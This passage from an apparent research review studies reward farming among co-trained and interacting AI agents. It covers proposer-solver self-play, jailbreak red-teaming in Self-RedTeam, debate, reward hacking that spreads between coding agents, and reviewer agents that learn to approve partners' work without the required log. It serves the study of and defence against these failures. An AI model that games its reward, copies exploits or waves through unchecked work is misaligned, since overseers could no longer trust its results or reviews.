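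The Stag Hunt illustrates why this can work. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together, a hunter who goes after a hare always earns 1, and a lone stag hunter loses 5. If each starts by choosing at random, hunting the stag earns −0.5 on average, so both learn to hunt hares. Now suppose a random change to the rewards removes the loss for hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag then earns 2 on average, and both learn to do it. When they return to the original game, neither gains by switching to hares, because hunting the stag together earns 4 and hunting a hare earns 1.

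Tang and colleagues found that the method discovered cooperative strategies in grid-based games and in the online game Agar.io, where standard methods always settled on a worse outcome. But the method uses the original reward to choose between the final policies. With the agreement reward, some altered games might produce pairs of honest reviewers and others pairs who approve everything. The original reward would then favor a pair who approve everything, since they earn 1 instead of 0.8. The method could help if the designer used an independent check to choose the pair instead. Further training on the agreement reward would then tend to preserve honest work, because joint working is a strict equilibrium.

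*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that partners in a cooperative game have no reason to expose each other's weaknesses, because both lose reward when one fails. In a small kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by self-play scored 240 with their own partners. One of them expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, and it scored only 4.6 with a partner that followed the different but sensible convention of moving counterclockwise.

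An obvious remedy is to reward some agents for making others fail, but those agents may sabotage the game. An existing method, *adversarial diversity*, tries to produce pairs of agents with genuinely different strategies by rewarding each pair for scoring well together and badly with members of other pairs. In the small kitchen, agents trained this way scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The second score was low because an agent that met a member of another pair stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish. From the scores alone, the pairs appeared to have found very different ways to cook.

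This is reward farming, because the agents learned to produce low scores between pairs, which were a proxy for different strategies, without developing different strategies. Training several agents together did not stop it, because the reward encouraged them to block the dispenser.

Rational Policy Gradient removes the incentive by giving each such agent a special training partner called a manipulator. The agent tries to earn as much of the game's ordinary reward as it can with its manipulator. Only the manipulator pursues the adversarial goal, and it can do so only by influencing what the agent learns. Each round of training has four steps:

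1. Temporary copies of the agents take one or more learning steps with their manipulators.
2. The updated copies play one another, and the program measures how well they meet the adversarial goal.
3. Each manipulator changes its behaviour in the direction that would have improved this result.
4. The real agents take a learning step with their manipulators.

The program discards the manipulators after training. An agent trained this way should learn a best response to some possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage. In the small kitchen, agents trained with this version of adversarial diversity scored 240 both with their own partners and with others. The original method's apparent diversity had been almost entirely sabotage.

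Rational Policy Gradient also made agents more robust. In one game, two agents earn a reward if they collect coins of the same colour, but they can't see each other's position. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 0.98 in training but 0.16 with a partner chosen to expose their weaknesses. Agents trained with one version of the method averaged 0.93 in training and 0.84 with such a partner.

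Lauffer and colleagues' method moves agents away from a narrow convention by making them practise with partners that reasonably follow a different one. They did not test whether it helps agents leave an equilibrium in which everyone earns little, and they have no proof that training always produces rational policies. When combined with adversarial diversity, the method takes roughly six times as long as ordinary self-play.

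"Rational" here is defined only by the game's reward. Approving everything is a best response to a reviewer who approves everything, so Rational Policy Gradient would allow it.

### Winning as both the reward and the task

Most of these agents are rewarded for winning, which is also what their designers want. A rival that stops an exploit in Go or StarCraft protects its own score, which also measures performance on the intended task. Language models that set and solve problems for each other may have no comparable measure of success. The games therefore provide good evidence that rivals can remove strategies that lower their own scores, but much weaker evidence that they remove reward farming.

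Suppose the outer level in Capture the Flag selected agents for the number of flags they picked up instead of the number of matches they won. Both teams could then gain by repeatedly tagging flag carriers and picking up the dropped flags. An agent that concentrated on bringing flags home might collect fewer pickups and end up copying the farmers. The agents would still be adapting to one another, but selection could spread the farming that selecting for wins would have removed.

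Researchers could test this by rewarding populations for pickups and training some against adapting opponents and others against frozen ones. They would have to check performance independently by counting wins against a fixed set of outside opponents, because a population's average win rate against itself is always 50 percent. If only the populations with adapting opponents returned to capturing flags, co-adaptation would be the likely cause. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. In Capture the Flag, selection already used the true result to adjust the proxy, and in Overcooked the sabotage continued until researchers changed what the agents were learning to maximise.

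## Language models trained against each other

When one copy of a language model writes a problem and another copy answers it, the designer needs a way to decide whether the answer is right, whereas in Go the rules determine who won. Researchers want this training to work because it would let models keep improving after people run short of new problems.

### The proposer-solver loop

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a design that several later studies have adopted. A single language model plays two roles. As the *proposer* it writes coding tasks, and as the *solver* it tries to complete them. When the task is to predict what a program will print, a round of training has five steps:

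1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program to find the true output.
3. A filter decides whether the task joins the pool of training tasks.
4. The solver takes a task from the pool and predicts the output several times.
5. Each role earns a reward, and the training program updates the model for both.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi explain in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) that the proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. For any other task, its reward is the fraction of the solver's attempts that fail. A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, but this reward drops to zero once the solver has mastered the task.

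*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains two separate copies of a model, a proposer that writes search questions and a solver that answers them. It relies on the solver's improvement to make simple questions earn less reward, so that the proposer has to find harder ones. This is the kind of autocurriculum Leibo and colleagues described, and it should break up any farm that consists of asking the same easy questions. It does not stop the proposer from writing tasks that are hard for a bad reason, or the solver from earning reward for wrong answers.

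### Consensus as the solver's reward

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what happens when parts of the loop lose contact with the truth. They trained a model with four billion parameters to predict the output of Python programs. Each role could have a grounded reward, which used the true output, or an ungrounded one:

- The solver answered each task 16 times, and each answer earned the share of the 16 that agreed with it. If all 16 agreed, each earned 1 even if they were wrong. A lone dissenter earned 1/16 even if it was right.
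- The proposer earned the share of the solver's attempts that failed, but "failed" meant that they differed from the output the proposer itself had claimed.

The solver's ungrounded reward is an agreement reward like those in peer prediction, except that one network gives all the answers.

The researchers also switched the filter on and off. With the filter on, a task joined the pool only if its program ran successfully and printed the same output twice. With it off, every readable task joined. They then repeated the experiment on a simpler counterpart of the task, in a small made-up language with 15 operators and two integer variables.

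| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Consensus | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
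| Ungrounded | Consensus | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

When both rewards were ungrounded, accuracy on Python rose to 0.67 with the filter and fell to 0.007 without it. The filter only removed tasks that had no definite answer and never tested the solver's answers.

A reward for consensus can teach a model to be accurate if its most common answer tends to be right. Suppose 10 of the 16 answers are correct and the other six share the same mistake. The correct answers each get a reward of 0.625, and the others get 0.375. The training method compares each reward with the group's average, about 0.53, and makes the correct answer more likely. The correct answer doesn't need a majority. If four answers are correct and the other 12 all differ, the correct ones get 0.25 each and the rest get 0.0625.

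If the ten matching answers were wrong, training would reinforce them just as much. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns the average reward, so the reward no longer changes the model. Without the filter, the gap between the solver's consensus reward and its true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that its answers almost always matched each other and were almost never right.

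Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad tasks earned more reward than clean ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The bad tasks therefore had substantial influence on training.

### Farming by the proposer

Without the filter, accuracy on Python collapsed even when both rewards used true outputs. Pu and colleagues found that the proposer had filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals are displayed, or side effects. For example, a program that prints an unordered set may print its members in a different order each time. The solver can't reliably predict the result, so the proposer earns a high reward without writing a difficult problem.

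Pu and colleagues say that the solver's reward then became uninformative. That explains why accuracy stopped improving, but it doesn't explain as easily why accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.002. Since one network played both roles, training it to write unpredictable programs may also have made its answers worse.

The twin task supports their account of the proposer. Every valid expression in its language evaluates to exactly one whole number, so the proposer couldn't write ambiguous tasks. Without the filter, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for consensus fell well below it. The test had only 150 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.08. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are therefore clear, but the rises to about 0.60 could be noise.

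Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When they rewarded the solver for consensus and left the filter off, accuracy on Python collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. They suggest that the better-informed proposer writes cleaner tasks, so the solver's answers agree more easily.

The payoffs suggest another explanation, that only a grounded proposer has a reason to supply tasks on which the consensus is false. It earns the most when all the solver's answers are wrong, whereas an ungrounded proposer can earn the maximum by claiming an output that the solver would never give. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the effect itself is uncertain. Both runs ended near zero on Python, the accuracies are reported without any measure of variation between repeated runs, and on the twin task the grounded proposer finished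 with the higher accuracy.

### How strict the filter has to be

Pu and colleagues then had the filter admit a fixed share of the tasks that failed its test, in runs where both roles had ungrounded rewards. When it admitted 5 percent of these tasks, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new Python programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 percent, but only 0.004 at 40 percent.

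The widening gap was an early warning, but only someone who knew the true outputs could have measured it. The average score on a broader test, covering several kinds of coding problem, revealed the damage later. At a leak of 40 percent, it was 0.329, slightly above the starting score of 0.313, even though the model had almost entirely lost the skill it was training on. It fell below the starting score only at a leak of 70 percent.

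A filter that lets through some invalid tasks can do more damage as the proposer writes more of them. Suppose the filter admits every valid task and 20 percent of invalid ones. Invalid tasks make up a sixth of those admitted if half of the proposer's tasks are invalid, and almost two thirds if 90 percent are. Pu and colleagues describe a feedback loop of this kind, in which bad tasks in the pool lead the proposer to write more of them.

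They support this with a theorem by Rad and colleagues about models that learn from an unreliable checker on fixed tasks. The theorem predicts that a model will keep learning as long as the checker does better than chance, which the leaking filter did at every leak rate below 100 percent. The comparison is loose because the theorem is about errors in rewarding answers, while the leak let in bad tasks.

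In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5 percent leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict filter. The run with a 5 percent leak from the start averaged 0.668 late in training. The feedback account gives no reason to expect a later leak to do more harm, so chance differences between runs may be large.

The model eventually stopped improving even with a perfectly strict filter. Late in training, less than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mostly because they were no longer at the right difficulty for the solver. The model kept learning from old tasks for a while and then stopped.

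### Is the collapse an equilibrium?

If we treat the 16 answers as separate players, unanimous error is a strict equilibrium. Switching to the truth together wouldn't raise their reward either, because unanimous truth also earns 1.

But a single network makes these choices, not separate agents, and each update changes all 16 answers and the proposer. Unanimous answers give the network nothing to learn from, so it stops changing. The same thing could happen to a model training alone on a fixed list of tasks. Pu and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who argue that rewards based on a model's own confidence fail when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

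Farming remains an equilibrium even with the filter. A solver that answered "0" to every task would earn the full consensus reward with the filter on or off. The filter seems to keep the model where training leads to correct answers, because on clear tasks the model's first guesses tend to converge on the right answer. The same filter might not be enough with a different starting model.

Researchers could test whether co-adaptation causes the collapse by freezing the proposer, leaving the filter off and rewarding the solver for consensus. If accuracy fell just as fast, the proposer's learning would not be responsible. Pu and colleagues trained the proposer in every run, so they did not run this test.

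### Frozen and learning proposers

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. In arithmetic and algebra, the solver answered each question four times and earned 1 point for each answer that matched the most common one. The proposer earned 1 point if some but not all of the answers agreed. Unlike in Pu and colleagues' setup, the proposer earned nothing when all the answers agreed, which gave it an incentive to write questions that the solver answered inconsistently. In programming, the proposer wrote five unit tests for each problem, and the solver's reward was the share of tests its code passed.

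| How often the proposer learned | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.791 | 0.440 | 0.320 |
| Never | 0.934 | 0.563 | 0.343 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.951 | 0.546 | 0.324 |
| Every 5 steps | 0.948 | 0.600 | 0.391 |
| Every step | 0.937 | 0.556 | 0.375 |

Most of the improvement in multiplication and linear equations occurred even when the proposer was not trained. Updating the proposer every five steps helped a little in all three subjects, but updating it more or less often gave mixed results. The proposer and solver shared weights, however, so training the solver may have changed the proposer even when the proposer itself was never updated.

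Consensus may have contributed less than these figures suggest. Rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format still raised accuracy on linear equations from 0.440 to 0.553. On multiplication, the same reward produced an accuracy of only 0.826, so the gain from consensus was much larger there.

These runs had no independent check in arithmetic or algebra, and they didn't collapse. But arithmetic questions have definite answers, and the model already got 79 percent of the multiplication test right, so its most common answer was usually correct. Chen and colleagues also report the best accuracy within 100 steps, so their table would not show a later decline. The false consensus in *Survive or Collapse* took about 200 steps to become complete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method can correct a model that keeps agreeing on a wrong answer.

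*CompassPlay* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a setup where running the code confirms the answers. Training the solver alone gave an average accuracy of 55.0 percent on coding tests and 48.0 percent on mathematics tests. Training the proposer as well, with the reward from *Absolute Zero*, gave 56.9 and 47.7 percent. The solver-only figures come from a single run, and there too the proposer shared the solver's changing weights. In these experiments, training the proposer seems to make only a modest difference, which isn't consistent across subjects.

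Co-adaptation may make it harder for a model to leave a farm by making its choices less varied. Chae and colleagues found that variety falls during self-play. In their smaller model, it fell more slowly when they froze the proposer, perhaps because the network then received updates for only one role. They didn't report how freezing the proposer affected accuracy. They also tried a proposer reward used by a related system, R-Zero. This reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and it lowered accuracy by about 2 percent.

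### Copying under a perfect proof checker

*CompassPlay* also reports a clear case of farming by a proposer that was a separate network from the solver. The task was to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved (the seed) and wrote a new one. It received a higher reward if learning to prove the new theorem would change the solver's network in nearly the same direction as learning to prove the seed. The designers meant this reward to measure how useful the new theorem would be for training.

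The easiest way to match the seed was to copy it. After 75 rounds, 96 percent of the theorems eligible for the reward were close copies of their seeds, and many differed only in variable names. Under the usual reward for difficulty, the share of copies had fallen below 1 percent by round 40.

The proof checker could not prevent this copying, since a copied theorem can have a valid proof. The solver might eventually have ended it by learning, because a theorem earned the proposer a reward only if the solver failed on some attempts, and copies would earn nothing once the solver could always prove them. That hadn't happened by round 75. The designers suppressed the copying by reducing the reward according to how many words the new theorem shared with its seed.

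### Language Self-Play

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer that a computer can check. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to ordinary instructions. One model alternated between writing instructions as the "challenger" and following them as the solver. A separate reward model, fixed during training, scored each response. In the basic version, the solver earned the score and the challenger lost the same amount, so the game was zero-sum.

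In some experiments the play eventually degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver often learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help the user.

The challenger controls only the instructions, which limits its ability to stop this even though it seems to have every reason to. If the reward model overrates Python whatever the request, changing the instructions does not change the reward from farming. The challenger had no way to signal to the reward model that an answer was useless, unlike the hiders in hide-and-seek, who could lock a ramp.

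Kuba and colleagues added a second reward to deal with the problem. A frozen copy of the original model scored each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for a clear instruction and a useful, well-written response, among other things. Both roles earned this score, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The researchers say training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

They don't measure how much the new reward reduced the Python answers. Their reported results come from a different reward model, which they found much more reliable. For those results, another language model, GPT-4o, compared each trained model with the original. The original would win a third of the time against itself, because wins, losses and ties are equally likely.

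| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of instructions | 40.9% |
| Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality reward | 40.6% |
| Ordinary training, then zero-sum self-play | 40.0% |
| Ordinary training, then self-play with the quality reward | 43.1% |

When self-play started from the original model, its two versions performed almost equally well. The quality reward made more difference after ordinary training. However, a better reward model may have done more to prevent farming than either version of self-play.

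Rewarding both roles for quality also rewards both for whatever the scorer overrates. The model became worse at one set of typical chatbot requests, and Kuba and colleagues suspect that self-play had shifted its practice towards orderly, structured instructions. The scorer is also only partly independent, because it started as the same network as the model it scores. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model against its own judgments fails structurally when the judge has no correct answer to compare with. Such training assumes that the model's verdict on an answer depends on whether the answer is correct.

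### Attackers and defenders

The best evidence that co-adapting language models can help each other comes from safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender responds. Half of the original requests are harmful and half only look harmful. A separate, fixed model judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender gets either wrong.

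The harmless requests block an obvious farm. If every request were harmful, the defender could earn the full reward by refusing everything.

The researchers trained some attackers against a fixed defender and some defenders against fixed attacks, providing the comparison with fixed opponents that the game experiments lacked. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used one tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, many of them variations on a "disinformation campaign". In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent, because a defender that kept learning prevented the attacker from settling on one successful tactic. The attacker facing a fixed defender also increasingly changed the intent of the requests it rewrote, preserving it only about 60 percent of the time.

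Repeating one tactic isn't always reward farming, because an attack that gets a harmful answer has exposed a real weakness. But it falls short of the wide range of attacks the designers wanted. Changing the intent of a request is closer to farming, since the attacker could then win without doing the rewriting task.

The defender benefited as well. The researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter model on a set of disguised harmful requests:

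| Training | Harmful answers | With added training on ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | |
| Against fixed attacks | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 37.2% |

Self-play without the conversation training made the model considerably worse at following ordinary instructions. Adding that training restored the ability but reduced the safety gain. A defender trained against fixed attacks quickly achieved nearly perfect training scores but did worse on new attacks, so its training score was a poor guide to its safety.

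### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the judge will rate the defender's response to any request as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe response scores less. The basic reasoning is short:

1. The defender can always refuse, so it can't average less than zero in equilibrium.
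2. The attacker is already using the requests that lower the defender's score the most.
3. Every other request must therefore give the defender at least as high a score, which is zero or more.

If the defender's responses vary at random, this argument guarantees only that their average score is at least zero, so several good responses could offset a rare unsafe one. The researchers acknowledge that training may not reach an exact equilibrium, and the rewards they use include extra terms that are not part of the zero-sum game.

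The theorem's most important limit is that "safe" means safe according to the judge. If the judge approves dangerous instructions whenever they begin with a warning, a defender that always adds the warning could satisfy the theorem while giving dangerous answers. Training would not push the attacker to expose this, because the attacker earns no reward for a response that the judge considers safe.

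Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether their gains depended on the judge. A model trained with one judge was still safer than before when tested with a different one. Automated attacks scored by other judges also succeeded less often, although the strongest still succeeded 66 percent of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76 percent. Nearly all the models also improved on four other tests that used fixed labels. These checks make it unlikely that the defender had merely learned to score well with its judge, but they can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

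### Debate with a weak judge

Debate training gives the opponent a more direct way to expose reward farming. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Unlike the challenger in Language Self-Play, a debater can explain to the judge why the other side's answer is wrong.

Suppose a polished false answer convinces the judge 70 percent of the time and an honest one 60 percent. A model trained alone will learn to give false answers. If an opponent's objections lower the success rate of false answers to 40 percent and leave the rate for honest ones unchanged, honest answers get more reward, even though the judge has not become more capable. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can follow the explanation. Two copies of one network may miss the same flaw, as KataGo's training partners did in Go, and training both sides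 to win may simply make false objections more convincing.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested the idea on questions about long texts. The judges, which were also language models, answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. Both kinds of training reward persuasion, so the comparison supports the claim that the opponent matters.

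*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that debate training reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts provide the reward. A weaker model judges stronger debaters and stays frozen throughout training, and the method relies on the debate to make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Testing whether this works requires comparing the winning answers with correct answers that the judge doesn't have, because debaters could convince the judge more often through either better answers or better persuasion.

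### Does an independent check explain the difference?

An independent check was neither necessary nor sufficient for these systems to succeed. In *Survive or Collapse*, models improved with no check on their answers as long as the tasks were clear, but when the tasks were unclear they collapsed even with a perfect reward for correct answers. Chen and colleagues' model improved at arithmetic by agreeing with itself. The proposer in *CompassPlay* farmed its reward even though a computer had verified every proof.

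The results make more sense if we ask whether a check covers the specific thing an agent could farm. Checking only answers still lets the proposer write unpredictable or copied tasks. A check that tasks have definite answers doesn't stop the solver from agreeing on wrong answers, so it is safe only while the solver's most common answers tend to be right. For an ordinary chatbot request, the reward model or judge has to cover everything, so agents can farm any consistent mistake it makes.

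These results also suggest that an opponent can replace part of a check when it can lower the reward for an exploit and gains by doing so. Both conditions held for the learning defender in Self-RedTeam, which made a repeated attack less successful, and they hold for a debater that can make a false answer less convincing. The challenger facing Python answers would have gained by lowering the solver's reward but couldn't. The grounded proposer in the consensus experiment lacked the incentive, because it earned more as the solver's answers got worse.

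These comparisons are between studies that used different models, tasks and lengths of training, so they can't establish the explanation. Only Pu and colleagues switched a check on and off with everything else fixed, and only in one family of coding tasks with one small model playing both roles. A stronger test would use separate networks for the two roles and independently vary whether the check covers the reward farming and whether the other agent is learning or frozen.

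## Language models that copy and review each other

Training changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Models can also adapt to one another while their weights stay fixed, because each response depends on the model's input. If that input includes another model's code or messages, or a record of past scores, the model may act differently than it would alone.

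A coding agent imitates a colleague when it reads the colleague's program, sees that it passed the tests, and writes its own the same way. This is closer to the imitation behind the replicator equation than to training. It can be much faster than training, since a few examples may be enough, and deleting the examples can undo it. It can also lead an agent to a reward farm it would never have found by itself.

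### Copying programs that passed

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether one coding agent's reward farming spreads to others. They used two automatic evaluators. The lenient one provided the proxy reward, and a program could pass it without solving the problem. The strict one compared the program's answers with the correct ones. A program counted as farming if it passed the lenient evaluator but failed the strict one, unless a further check showed that it failed for reasons unrelated to farming. The researchers inspected 400 flagged programs by hand and found no false alarms.

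The two source agents started as small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family. Each source first learned facts about the test environment from synthetic documents and then trained on the lenient evaluator until it farmed reward. The targets were fourteen models without this training. Before solving a problem, a target saw three, five or ten of a source's programs for other problems, with a note that all of them had passed.

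The table shows how often some of the targets farmed after seeing ten examples. The last column covers only cases where the target's first program failed, after which the target could revise it up to eight times. It gives the share of those cases in which the target farmed at least once.

| Target | Qwen source | Gemma source | Qwen source, after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
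| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are both strong models, so the difference between 84.9 and 0.4 percent probably isn't due to ability. But GPT-5.5 farmed in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt had failed, so testing only first attempts would have missed most of the risk.

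A low farming rate also doesn't show that a model is unable to farm. Llama-3.3-70B copied nothing from the Qwen source's ten programs. But when the same source instead wrote plans for Llama and revised them after each failure, Llama farmed on 40.9 percent of problems, compared with none when the planner was clean.

### When farming outlasts its source

Hu and colleagues then built chains of six coders, all using the same clean model. The first coder saw a source's programs, and each later coder saw only passing programs from the coder before it.

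On the full set of problems, farming generally faded as correct solutions diluted the bad examples. It lasted longer on hard problems, defined as those a model solved in at most half of its attempts. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro that began with the Gemma source, farming increased after the source had left. Later coders also added comments that justified the exploit, and these became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. Ten examples from the sixth coder led Qwen3-235B to farm in 87.1 percent of its programs, compared with 15.6 percent for examples from the original source.

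The researchers summarise the early spread with a *propagation factor*,

R = kθ/u.

Let k be the number of examples each coder sees, θ the probability that it farms after seeing exactly one bad example, and u the probability that it passes the lenient evaluator after seeing no bad examples. If a small share x of the shared programs are bad, a coder sees a bad one with probability about kx and then farms with probability θ, so it produces a bad program with probability about kθx. Only passing programs are shared with the next coder, so the bad share among that coder's examples is about kθx/u = Rx.

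With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, a coder that passes 40 percent of the time has R = 1.25. If 1 percent of the examples are bad, about 1.25 percent of the next set will be bad, and farming grows. A coder that passes 80 percent of the time has R = 0.625, and farming dies out. Both coders have the same tendency to farm, but the second produces more good programs for others to copy.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate of R was 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the bad example included a justification and below 1 when it did not. The researchers also tested dilution by adding correct programs to the pool of candidates. The formula predicted that farming would start to decline once these added programs made up about 53 percent of the pool. Farming grew with no added programs, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent. This is good support for the formula,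 although each condition had only three chains.

The formula assumes that coders see random samples of earlier programs, that their response rates stay fixed and that they never farm without a bad example. It also applies only while bad examples are rare, so a value of R below 1 doesn't guarantee that existing farming will collapse. Suppose a coder that sees one, two, three, four or five bad examples farms with probability 10, 30, 60, 80 or 90 percent, and when it doesn't farm, it passes honestly 80 percent of the time. R is still 0.625, so a few bad examples soon disappear. But if more than about 46 percent of the examples are bad at the start, their share rises and settles near 80 percent.

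### Reviewers and sound work

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review. Asking coders to check their own programs before submitting them reduced farming for every model tested, but most still farmed sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most bad programs, and several let almost none through. Even the reviewers that caught nearly everything rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more bad programs when told the lenient evaluator had passed them.

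When coders learn from the programs a reviewer accepts, rejecting sound programs can also help farming spread, because it removes good examples that would have diluted the bad ones. If the reviewer accepts a share h of bad programs and a share s of the other passing programs, the propagation factor changes from R to Rh/s. With R estimated at 3.40, a reviewer that accepts 20 percent of bad programs and 90 percent of the others lowers the factor to 0.76, so farming dies out. If the reviewer catches just as many bad programs but accepts only half of the others, the factor is 1.36 and farming can spread.

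A similar pattern appears when a model chooses between finished programs. Claude Opus 4.7 combined four agents' work into one answer. When only the Gemma source's program had passed the lenient evaluator, the final answer farmed reward in 42.7 percent of cases. When at least one clean agent's program had also passed, the final answer never farmed reward.

### Imitation is different from an equilibrium

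Farming persists among several agents in these chains, but an agent's reward for farming does not depend on whether the others farm. The lenient evaluator passes or fails each program regardless of what the other coders submit, so a coder that solves a problem honestly gets the same pass even if everyone else farms. In the agreement game, by contrast, a reviewer that starts working while its partner farms drops from 1 point to 0.5.

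Other coders spread farming by supplying the idea, an example of it working, and sometimes an excuse. In the attempts used to estimate R, the Gemini models never farmed when all their examples were sound. Removing the bad examples should therefore end this kind of spread. Removing them would not end a joint farming equilibrium among reviewers that still knew how to approve everything, because approving would remain each reviewer's best response.

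Farming can also spread through the assignment of work, without any coder copying another. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator, a model that assigns tasks, choose among four coders using their past programs and pass records. Several orchestrators chose the farming coder more often than they chose a clean version of the same model. The orchestrators relied on the proxy reward, and the farming coder's share of the work grew, as a successful strategy's share does in the replicator equation.

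### Accepting work without evidence

A second group of experiments tests agents that are supposed to check each other. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) begins with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents jointly broke into Hugging Face, but its experiments use a much simpler setting without any attack. In a game designed by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, two agents go through ten episodes together. In each episode, they solve separate tasks, exchange messages and decide whether to accept each other's work.

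An agent is allowed to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete work log. In the main version of the game, the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters, and the logs usually run to between 3,000 and 17,000. The full log doesn't fit, so the agents should always reject. The intended task is to approve only what the evidence supports, but the proxy reward depends on whether the verdict matches the correctness of the partner's work.

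Let p be the probability that the partner's work is correct. An agent without evidence earns 10p points on average if it accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects. The agents solved about 87 percent of their tasks, so these averages are about 8.7 and 1.3. Accepting earns more points whenever p is above one half.

The agents learned this from their own records. In the first episode, no agent accepted work without the log. After an agent rejected work and learned that it had been correct, it often wrote a private note loosening the rule, such as "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". By the sixth episode, every agent built on the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, had accepted work without the log. Over all ten episodes, both agents accepted without evidence 65.0 percent of the time.

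A penalty for approving faulty work is an obvious remedy, but it has to be large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Accepting without evidence still pays unless λ is greater than

(4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87 this is about 11. If the agents improved until p was 0.99, it would be 196, so it becomes harder to get reviewers to check anything as the workers get better.

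Luo and colleagues instead reward the evidence behind a verdict:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work faulty | −1 | 1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better by 1 point at any value of p. But an agent can earn 1 point by obtaining the log, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy either. A computer compares the log with the messages to check whether it arrived, so the agents can't earn this reward just by agreeing with each other.

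Their training method also credits each message and private note according to the verdicts it affects, and separately rewards agents for solving their own tasks. After 192 practice games of six episodes each, the rate of joint acceptance without evidence over ten episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent. Task success was almost unchanged, at 86.5 percent compared with 87.0. In a shorter comparison without the reward for solving tasks, success fell to 80.8 percent.

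In the version where the log could be sent, the agents accepted 92.3 percent of the time when it arrived in full, about as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject. But 33.0 percent of their verdicts in that version still accepted work without a complete log, down from 47.5 percent. Many of these followed a log that was nearly complete or in a slightly different format. All the tests used variants of one game, so they don't show whether the agents would follow a different rule about evidence.

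### Does acceptance pay because the partner accepts?

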